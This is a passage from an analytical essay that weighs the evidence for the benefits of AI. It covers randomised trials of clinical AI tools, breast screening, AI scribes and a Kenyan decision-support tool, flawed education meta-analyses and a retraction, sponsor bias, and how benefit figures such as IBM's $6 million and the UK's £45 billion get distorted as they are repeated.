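*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,422 patient visits to an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. Some beds, chosen at random, had a screen showing how the patient's predicted risk was changing, and the others had normal care. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government agency, supported the work, and the trial's 2021 protocol lists authors from AMP3D, the company behind the display.

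The display made no difference to the main outcome, which included deaths, cardiac arrests and emergency transfers to intensive care. AONL's *AI tool shows promise in predicting deteriorating patient condition* describes an analysis, apparently of the same trial, in which the tool accurately predicted which patients would get worse. But ward staff did not have to act when a score rose, and experienced heart nurses may already have known which patients to worry about.

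The trial also had a flaw that could have hidden a benefit. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, and the researchers stopped counting those patients when they moved. Sicker patients tended to be moved to the displays, so if a patient got worse in an ordinary bed and was moved, her later crisis did not count against the ordinary beds. Keim-Malpass and colleagues acknowledge that this undermined the randomisation. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from simply putting up a screen, but weak evidence against a small one.

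A different warning system had a much better result. CONCERN, developed at Columbia University, uses nurses' behaviour as well as their measurements. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses who are uneasy about a patient check on her more often and at unusual times, and that the software turns this into an hourly risk score the whole team can see. NEJM Journal Watch reports that in a randomised trial with about 60,000 admissions to 74 hospital units, 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

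The trial assigned whole units, though, and with only 74 of them, one group could have started with somewhat sicker patients by chance, so it would be good to see the result repeated. Still, the trial measured deaths rather than a surrogate outcome, and CONCERN has a plausible advantage over the Virginia display because it gives doctors information that nurses have and they may not. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes another trial, in which AI read the heart traces of 15,965 hospital patients and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. That trial also met its main goal.

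### Breast screening

MASAI is the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. It compared the usual European practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them. The Swedish Cancer Society, Sweden's regional cancer centres and the Swedish government paid for the trial, rather than the company selling the AI.

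*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. These tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

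| | With AI (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial tested whether AI raised the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly met this standard.

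The same data do not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The difference is 11 cancers, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 (√(82 + 93)). Yet the announcement that ecancer republished presents the 12% difference as an established reduction, and so does the seller, ScreenPoint Medical, according to Femtech Insider. There were also fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI (43, against 59 without), which is encouraging, but chance could explain that difference too.

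The evidence that AI increases the number of cancers found at screening is much stronger. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, and false alarms hardly changed. Whether this benefits the women depends on what the extra cancers would have done if screening had missed them. For about 1.42 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. On these estimates, no more than about 15% of the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years.

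The rest would have surfaced later or never. Finding a cancer three years early may save a life, but finding one that would never have caused trouble, known as overdiagnosis, leads to needless surgery and worry. Both raise the share of cancers found at screening, so the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% could come from either or both. Sánchez notes that none of MASAI's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds should help show how much is overdiagnosis, because if AI mostly finds cancers early, fewer should turn up in the same women next time.

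The strongest result may be that radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The women were no worse off on any outcome the trial reported. The 44% comes from a count, unlike the time savings that office workers reported. But it may overstate the time saved, because more of the mammograms left for radiologists look suspicious, and those may take longer to read. The saving also depends on double reading. In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. The trial was also limited to one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, all in Sweden.

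AI has also improved detection in colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI's help and in 40.4% without it. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and nobody has measured how many cancers this prevented. There is also some evidence that using AI weakens doctors' skills. In another study, doctors who had got used to AI found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced, though this was only a before-and-after comparison. If AI does weaken doctors' skills, trials that compare doctors with and without it will start to overstate its benefit, because the doctors working without AI will be worse than they used to be.

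### AI note-taking

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Microsoft said in 2024 that clinicians using its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved five minutes per patient, a figure that came from a survey of users.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to use the AI scribe DAX, to use another called Nabla, or to carry on as before. They took the time spent on notes from the records system instead of asking the doctors. Doctors offered Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those offered DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference too small to distinguish from none.

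The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If the scribes saved no time on the other visits, Nabla could have saved around 30% on the visits where doctors used it, and DAX about 5%. Doctors choose which visits to record, so both figures are rough, and the products have probably improved since. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a saving of five minutes per patient.

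Burnout may be a better measure of an AI scribe's benefit than time saved. In a second randomised trial, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that a scribe reduced burnout. The clinicians rated their own burnout and knew whether they had the scribe, which could have biased their answers, but there is no better way to find out whether people feel worn out than to ask them. If less burnout means that fewer doctors leave, a hospital could easily recover the price of the software.

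There is little evidence on cost. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (2025), a non-profit that evaluates health technology, concluded in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* that the financial effects were unclear. American hospitals can charge more for a visit when the notes record more diagnoses. If an AI scribe pays for itself this way, the hospital gains at the expense of the insurer or patient, and the net benefit to the health system could be zero.

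### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends clinicians' notes to an OpenAI language model as they type. A green light means no concerns, and a yellow one comes with advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing.

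In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda had given the AI tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Errors were very common by these raters' standards, with treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it.

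The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so the tool could raise ratings without improving care. The evidence that patients benefited was weaker. When Penda phoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had also coached clinicians to act on the alerts after noticing in the first month that many ignored them, so the study measured the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

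A second trial, with patients' health as its main outcome, followed within days. The Gates Foundation paid for it and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it, though some Penda staff were again among the authors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

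Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The trial's main estimate, which adjusts for clinic and clinician, is that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two results point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Adjustment is right because, if treatment fails more often at some clinics than others, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. But the benefit appears only after adjustment and its interval includes no effect, so the result justifies little beyond running a bigger trial.

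NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the AI group had more failures. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, says in the article that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling that many at this trial's rate would take more than three years. GPT-4o, the model this trial tested, was already far behind the best models when the results came out.

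As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. But when the researchers checked particular decisions, they found little improvement. Among patients with a fever, the decision about antibiotics was right for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other. Diagnoses of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children did not differ significantly either. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest gains. Another possible explanation is that AI improved the notes more than the care.

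The tool probably had less effect because clinicians were reluctant to take its advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. Penda also had an established programme of audits and feedback, so it had less room to improve than a typical clinic. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might do more in places with lower standards of care, which is plausible but untested.

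The case for buying AI Consult may rest on its price. The language model cost about four cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and running the rest of the system. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group, although the researchers made that comparison after seeing the main results. At such a low price, a very small improvement in health would make the tool worthwhile. The trial showed no sign that it harmed anyone, but was too small to detect rare harms.

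### What simulated cases can show

The newest diagnostic systems are far better than GPT-4o. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

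This is a much harder test than exam questions, because the system has to decide what to find out. Including emergency cases also addresses the objection that journals publish strange cases ordinary doctors rarely see. The results are strong evidence that the AI can diagnose better than a generalist working from the same simulated information.

The finding is not yet a benefit claim, because the study had no patients whose health could improve. The study also compared AI with doctors, while a hospital that bought the system today would most likely give it to doctors to use, which can produce a very different result. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 on its own scored 92% on written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 mostly did not use its better answers and scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it.

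A hypothetical example shows how much of an AI's benefit could be lost if doctors rarely follow its advice. Suppose a doctor working alone would correctly diagnose 47 of 100 emergency patients, while the AI would correctly diagnose 80, including 40 of the doctor's 47 and 40 of the 53 she gets wrong. If she always deferred to the AI, 80 patients would be diagnosed correctly. If she changed her mind in only a fifth of disagreements, about the rate at which Kenyan clinicians fully followed red alerts, she would gain eight correct diagnoses and lose one or two, for a total of about 54.

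A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment and the new treatment works better. Some of the 53 patients would have received the right drug anyway, recovered without one, or come back the next day and been diagnosed correctly. Real patients also forget things, describe symptoms badly and wait hours for a scan. A randomised trial in emergency departments could measure the combined effect of all this. The gap Microsoft found is large enough to make such a trial well worth running. The trial should probably include a group in which doctors must give a reason for overruling the AI.

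## When does peer review fail to make a benefit finding reliable?

Waymo's crash papers and many of the medical trials appeared in peer-reviewed journals, which readers often take as a guarantee that the findings are reliable. In peer review, an editor sends a paper to a few other researchers in the field, who point out problems and advise on whether to publish it. These reviewers work mostly from the submitted text and seldom repeat the analysis.

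Research on AI in education shows how much peer review can miss. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that all 39 existing meta-analyses on the subject found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college teacher, audited 14 of them by checking their statistics and a sample of the studies they combined. He concluded that none of the 14 supported its own claims. Other papers had already cited them more than 3,000 times and were adding about 200 citations a month.

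### How a meta-analysis pools results

A meta-analysis first puts every study on the same scale, because marks out of 20 can't sensibly be averaged with marks out of 100. The analyst divides the difference between the two groups' mean scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores vary. An effect of 0.5 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 69th percentile.

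The analyst then weights each study by its precision, so a study with four times as many students counts for up to four times as much. Most analysts also allow for real differences between studies, which makes the weights more equal. The pooled effect is the weighted average, and its confidence interval generally narrows as more studies are added.

Suppose ten teams each give an AI tutor to 20 students and compare them with 20 others, and the tutor makes no difference at all. With groups this small, chance will still produce gaps. The standard error of each result is about √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32, so the ten results might be

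−0.50, −0.30, −0.20, −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50.

They average zero, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.20, which is the right answer. Now suppose that journals publish only the five favourable ones. The pooled effect becomes

(0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.24,

with an interval from −0.04 to 0.52. A careful reader might still hesitate. But if there had been 100 such studies and journals had published the favourable half, the average would be about the same and the interval would run from 0.15 to 0.33. The benefit would look firmly established, although the tutor did nothing. When publication is this selective, a bigger literature only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

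O'Neill found signs of this selection before anyone had submitted a paper. Two-thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. A researcher with a null result would reasonably have sent it elsewhere or left it unpublished, though this doesn't prove that editors rejected null results.

Meta-analysts can worsen publication bias by trying to be rigorous. In one of the best-known meta-analyses of ChatGPT, Deng and colleagues (2025) included only peer-reviewed articles and conference papers. This rule excluded any null result that no journal accepted.

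### What the pooled studies compared

Some of the studies in the audited meta-analyses could not have shown that AI helps people learn. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another found that students who used an AI chatbot felt less anxious. O'Neill also found impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist. Some studies cited papers about generative AI supposedly published before the technology was available to the public.

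O'Neill's audit is a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, and its findings may not apply to the 25 meta-analyses he left out. But a peer-reviewed check reached a similar conclusion. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked the studies behind two ChatGPT meta-analyses, one by Deng and colleagues that reported an effect of 0.70 and one by Wang and Fan (2025) that reported 0.87. Lawson and colleagues counted the students with and without ChatGPT as comparable only if both groups got the same general kinds of teaching, the same practice for the test and the same study time.

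In seven comparisons from the first meta-analysis and eight from the second, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. In one study, students translated a text, half of them with ChatGPT and half by hand. The table covers only comparisons in which the ChatGPT group did significantly better on a test taken without ChatGPT.

| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by ChatGPT | 27 | 18 |
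| Groups were comparable | 1 | 2 |
| Groups were not comparable | 11 | 6 |
| Too little information to tell | 15 | 10 |

The two columns overlap heavily because 31 articles were in both meta-analyses. The bottom row matters because a badly described experiment may still have been fair. When Lawson and colleagues gave every study the benefit of the doubt, including those that did not measure learning directly, about two-thirds passed.

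Their standard is also stricter than some schools need. A school that would otherwise offer no homework help may not care whether the benefit comes from ChatGPT in particular or from having any help at all. But it should still want to know whether a cheaper kind of help would work as well, which it can't learn from a comparison with no help.

### The retraction

Wang and Fan's paper, published in May 2025 in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, a journal from the publisher of *Nature*, pooled 51 studies and suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in education. Its reported effect of 0.87 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 81st percentile, which very few school programmes of any kind achieve.

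Critics spotted problems within weeks. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic reported errors in the data taken from the underlying studies and asked the journal to consider retracting the paper. They had first corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving the problems. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they also pointed out that Wang and Fan's own chart of results implied an effect nearer 0.5.

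Lawson and colleagues found that the 51 articles included a duplicate, a study that another journal had already retracted, one that did not compare students who used ChatGPT with students who didn't, and another meta-analysis. In 33 of the 51, fewer than 35 students had used ChatGPT.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the notice mentioned "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" but gave no details. By then people had opened the paper 492,000 times. Springer Nature, the publisher, told Plagiarism Today that Wang and Fan never answered its messages.

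A reviewer could have noticed the mismatch between the chart and the headline figure from the paper alone. Other errors take much more work to find. Lawson's team of five had two people assess every study, but the two agreed only 60% of the time on the first attempt, so the team had to rewrite its criteria. No journal can expect that much work from a volunteer reviewer. Peer review also delayed the correction. Lawson and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025, and the journal accepted it a year later, two months after the retraction.

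Reviewers also tend to apply their field's usual standards, which are loose. *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses* (Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues, 2025) examined 247 meta-analyses of school programmes, not just those using AI. Few had registered a plan in advance, shared their data or used the statistical methods that specialists recommend.

### What remains after correction

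Statisticians can estimate how many results have gone unpublished. If small studies report large gains but hardly any report losses, the losses have probably gone unpublished, and a model can lower the average effect to account for them. Bartoš and colleagues applied such a model to 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*. Their count is higher than O'Neill's because the two drew on different sets of papers. The correction cut the average effect by about two thirds, to 0.196, with an interval from zero to 0.323.

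Even the corrected average is of little use to a school, because the model predicts an effect anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9 in a new study, which ranges from large harm to large benefit. Jané (2025), in *When Evidence Synthesis Obscures*, objects that combining meta-analyses compounds their flaws and hides real variation. Bartoš and colleagues partly avoid this by using the results of individual studies instead of the average from each meta-analysis. But correcting for missing studies can't fix a comparison with students who got no teaching.

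O'Neill is also running his own meta-analysis. The effects in its 44 well-designed experiments range from very helpful to very harmful and average roughly zero, according to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026). That result is preliminary, but a small average effect would fit both his figures and those of Bartoš and colleagues. Stanford researchers were similarly selective when summarizing evidence on schools. They judged 20 of the almost 900 studies they collected good enough to include, though they have since found 32 more.

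Beth Tipton, a specialist in meta-analysis at Northwestern University, thinks the question is too broad, like asking whether maths teaching works. Two narrower meta-analyses give different estimates, both well below what Wang and Fan reported. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), which covers generative AI in mathematics, estimates an effect of 0.50 with little sign of publication bias, though its interval runs from zero to 0.72. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) puts the effect on learning to program between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on which single study the analysts leave out.

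### Trials that measure learning

A study of whether AI helps students learn has to measure what they can do without it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved high-school students' math practice work but lowered their results on an exam taken without it. A version designed with safeguards largely avoided the harm. If the study had measured only practice, it would have reported success for both versions.

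*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest favourable result from a strong design. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as tutors that set practice questions or simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait at least a term. They compared each class's supervised exam results with its results in earlier years. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes using the tools, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Ordinary chatbot use didn't count as an AI tool, so the gain is in addition to any effect of students' existing ChatGPT use.

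In a survey of students in the AI classes, 16 times as many said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse. But official course evaluations were no better than in classes without the tools, which is a reason not to judge educational AI by asking its users.

The trial has some weaknesses. Li and colleagues excluded ten class-terms whose exams could have allowed AI, under a rule they had not registered in advance. Excluding them was probably right, because those exams would have measured students and AI together. The instructors had agreed to build something, so the result may not apply to instructors who have AI imposed on them. The instructors in the trial also knew which group they were in, and if they set and marked their own exams, they could have unintentionally favoured the AI classes.

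*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports a trial that comes closer to isolating the effect of the AI itself. More than 6,000 middle-school students used the same maths practice software, with or without an AI tutor. Students with the tutor attempted fewer questions but answered them more accurately. A week later, the clearest gains were among those who also had to master one topic before starting the next, and even these gains were only marginally significant.

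Random assignment doesn't help much if students then drop out of the trial. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an effect of 0.33 for Medly, a tutoring platform, in science courses for British teenagers. But 28% of the AI group and 33% of the other students never took the final test. The result is too high if keen students gave up after being refused the platform, and it could be too low if struggling students did.

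Wang and Fan's paper had passed peer review, while Li and colleagues posted their trial as a preprint. Unreviewed papers can also be unreliable. A celebrated paper on AI and materials discovery, which had not been peer reviewed, was later withdrawn over doubts about its data. But peer review is a weaker guide to these results than whether the control group was taught and whether students took the test without AI.

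### When the seller runs or pays for the study

Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers on how the results of drug and device studies differ when the manufacturer sponsors them. The review was for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

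The sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on most standard checks of trial design, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got the treatment. Any bias therefore probably comes from choices those checks don't cover, such as testing a product against a weak alternative. Companies may also get better results without bias, by saving expensive trials for the products most likely to work.

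The same comparison would be hard to make for medical AI, because companies sponsored all but two of the registered trials that the census of FDA-authorised devices found.

One of the better trials in education comes from Google, which sells the AI being tested. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students, to use Google's AI model in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. Google registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and score the tests without knowing who had used the AI. In this respect, the trial is better protected against bias than the one at 19 universities. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.488.

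Google's interest shows more in how it presents the result. It equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This implies that students in comparable countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a year, so a modest improvement sounds very large. Google also reports a gain of 0.380 for students who completed the intended 12 hours. That is close to the overall effect divided by 69%, the share of students who reached 12 hours. Dividing this way assumes that students who used the AI for less time gained nothing. Google's own estimate of 0.016 per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 for 12 hours, half the reported figure.

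The trial tested a package of AI, shared computers and work in pairs, as Google largely acknowledges. Students who were already strong gained the most. Google hopes to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker students, so its disclosure of this result is a point in favour of its reporting.

An earlier trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), provides weaker evidence for a bolder claim. Among its 165 students, those tutored by the AI did at least as well as those chatting with human tutors, but a human tutor checked every message the AI drafted and could rewrite it. The result is evidence for supervised AI, which costs more than AI working alone.

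Funding is therefore a reason to check a study more carefully, and sometimes the study passes. A seller can even be more cautious than a journal. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged in its own review of the research that there were few large studies of generative AI in classrooms and no long-term data. Wang and Fan, who both worked at a university, had recommended classroom use of generative AI to governments that same year.

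Waymo's employees wrote its peer-reviewed papers, which became much more convincing once the insurers' researchers also found fewer crashes using their own method. Outsiders can't easily check the result of Google's trial, because its data is listed as unavailable to the public in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials. They will probably have to run another trial.

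## How do benefit figures change as they are repeated?

Most people who rely on a benefit figure have never seen the study behind it. They read the number in a speech, a news story or another paper, and whoever put it there may have found it the same way. A figure can gain authority through this repetition without any new evidence. People sometimes drop a caution, as ministers did when they told Parliament about the 26 minutes without adding that users had estimated them. They may present a forecast as a result, or a correlation as a cause, as IBM did when it wrote that companies with security AI "cut" their costs. They may also apply a subgroup's figure to everyone, or cite a summary instead of the original study, which makes it harder for the next reader to find out what the study measured.

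### Mapping who cites whom

Steven Greenberg, a neurologist, studied this process in the medical journal *BMJ* in 2009. He traced the claim that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease also damages the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease. He mapped 675 citations among 242 papers related to the claim and checked which papers had their own data. Some of the early experiments supported the claim and others weakened it, but later authors almost always cited the supportive ones.

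Greenberg called this citation distortion. Besides the bias against unfavourable papers, he found amplification, in which papers with no data on the question repeat the claim, so the number of supporting papers grows without new evidence. He also found what he called invention, which includes the "conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone".

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies the same method to 51 follow-up studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Believers in the operation mostly cited each other, and a paper that questioned its effectiveness received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces a set of claims about food through 764 documents and a set about water through 2,926. It measures how many citation paths end in a document that gives no source or does not contain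 the claim.

A map like this shows how many separate pieces of evidence underlie all the citations, which may be one or none, but it can't show that a claim is false. Figures about AI are harder to map because many spread through press releases, speeches and news stories that lack reference lists. Tracing a figure through these sources means comparing dates and wording.

### IBM's $6 million

On 29 July 2026 IBM announced that AI-enabled breaches, mostly involving deepfakes or AI-enabled malware, had cost an average of $6 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reported this correctly the same day.

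Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), also published that day, misreported the figures. Its headline described AI as "Helping Push the Average Cost of a Data Breach to $6 Million", and the article gave the previous year's average as $4.99 million, which implies a 20% rise. The previous year's average was actually $4.44 million, and the rise was 12%. The article also said that attackers had used AI in one in four breaches, but IBM's figure was one in four *malicious* breaches, which excludes accidental ones.

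A careful reader could have caught the first mistake, the $6 million average, from the article alone. The article gives average costs of $4.56 million for data stored on a company's own premises, $5.38 million for data in the public cloud and $5.39 million for data spread across several kinds of storage. An overall average can't be higher than every average that goes into it, so $6 million is impossible unless the article left out some kind of storage that was extremely expensive.

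IBM's headline made the mistake easy because it left out the figure for all breaches. It read "One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled, Costing Companies $6 Million on Average". IBM's page for the report instead gave $6 million as the figure for "an AI model inversion attack", which is a way of extracting a model's training data. The two figures may be separate findings that happen to match, but the page doesn't make that clear. IBM's British press release, *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), changed "enabled" to "generated", which suggests a much larger role for AI.

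Underhill reported the averages correctly but wrote that AI-driven attacks "added" about $1 million to the cost, which is a causal claim. Part of that difference may instead reflect which companies attackers chose. In IBM's data, about 62% of the AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, most often financial and energy companies, and breaches at financial companies cost $6.3 million on average, whether or not AI was involved.

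The $6 million is a cost, but sellers of security products use breach costs to show what a buyer could save. If a tool cut the cost of a breach by a third, mistaking $6 million for the overall average would overstate the saving by about $340,000 per breach.

### The 95% failure rate

Figures that cast doubt on AI's benefits spread in the same way. In July 2025, researchers at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, published *The GenAI Divide*. They wrote in its summary that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of investment. In August, *Fortune* reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Technology shares fell that week, and many journalists named the report as one of the reasons.

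The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The 5% success figure comes from their comparison of how far organisations had got with AI.

| | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| AI tools built for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

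Most of the 95% had never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. Of the 20% of all organizations that had piloted one, a quarter succeeded (5/20). The failure rate for these pilots was therefore at most 75%, since some may still have been running. For pilots of general chatbots, the failure rate was 20%.

The standard for success was also demanding. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Companies that had not measured any effects would therefore be grouped with those that had seen no benefit. The researchers called their figures, which came from interviews instead of company accounts, "directionally accurate", but the headlines omitted these caveats. The report also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, and the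 results of official pilots would not include any benefit from those.

The report recommended AI systems that learn from feedback and work together as agents, which is what NANDA develops. That is as much a reason to discount this figure as it would be to discount a vendor's 95% success rate, though it doesn't make the data wrong. Forrester found that only 15% of AI decision-makers had seen higher profits. This suggests that visible financial returns were uncommon in 2025, which is a more modest claim than that nearly every pilot failed.

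### The UK's £45 billion

The UK government's most prominent savings figure began as an estimate of what might be possible. The *State of digital government review*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 21 January 2025, put the public sector's "unrealised savings and productivity benefits" at over £45 billion a year, achievable through "full potential digitisation".

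The stronger version came out two days before the review, in the UK government's *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, which described public services as already "missing out on" the money. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, called it a "jackpot", but added the condition "if we get technology adoption right".

Ministers later divided the total into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). These parts add up to £46 billion. None of them is an estimate for AI alone. Most of AI's contribution would presumably fall within the £36 billion, but that figure would also include savings from simpler forms and ordinary software. The minister expected "a sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable,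 meaning that they would reduce spending, but gave no figure. The department was still working out how much investment the benefits would require.

The method behind the £45bn savings figure became public only gradually. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that, in April 2025, a minister wrote to MPs explaining that officials had analysed central government, the NHS and the police, then scaled the result up to the whole public sector. The letter gave no date for achieving the savings. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess".

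At an October 2025 hearing, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said the department had assumed that 100% of routine tasks could be automated (*Oral evidence*, 2025). The department's methodology note, as quoted by the technology news site Verdict, "does not assess the current feasibility of automating them using existing AI capabilities". The £36 billion is therefore an estimate of what routine work costs, on the assumption that machines could take it over.

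Journalists also dropped this distinction when they wrote about particular jobs. Officials had estimated that 62% of an administrative assistant's work was routine. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* presented this as an estimate of what AI could do, using the word "therefore" to link "routine" to "could be automated with AI". Verdict found a similar headline on a Politico story, although the story's text reported that the government had not assessed what AI could do.

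#### From digital reform to AI

On 13 March 2025, Starmer, then Prime Minister, told an audience in Hull that with digital reform "we can make massive savings, £45 billion savings in efficiency" (Starmer, 2025, *PM remarks on the fundamental reform of the British state*). His next sentence called AI "a golden opportunity". Verdict combined the two statements in its report that day and reported him as saying that AI would create the £45 billion. The transcript doesn't support this, although a listener could understandably have heard it that way.

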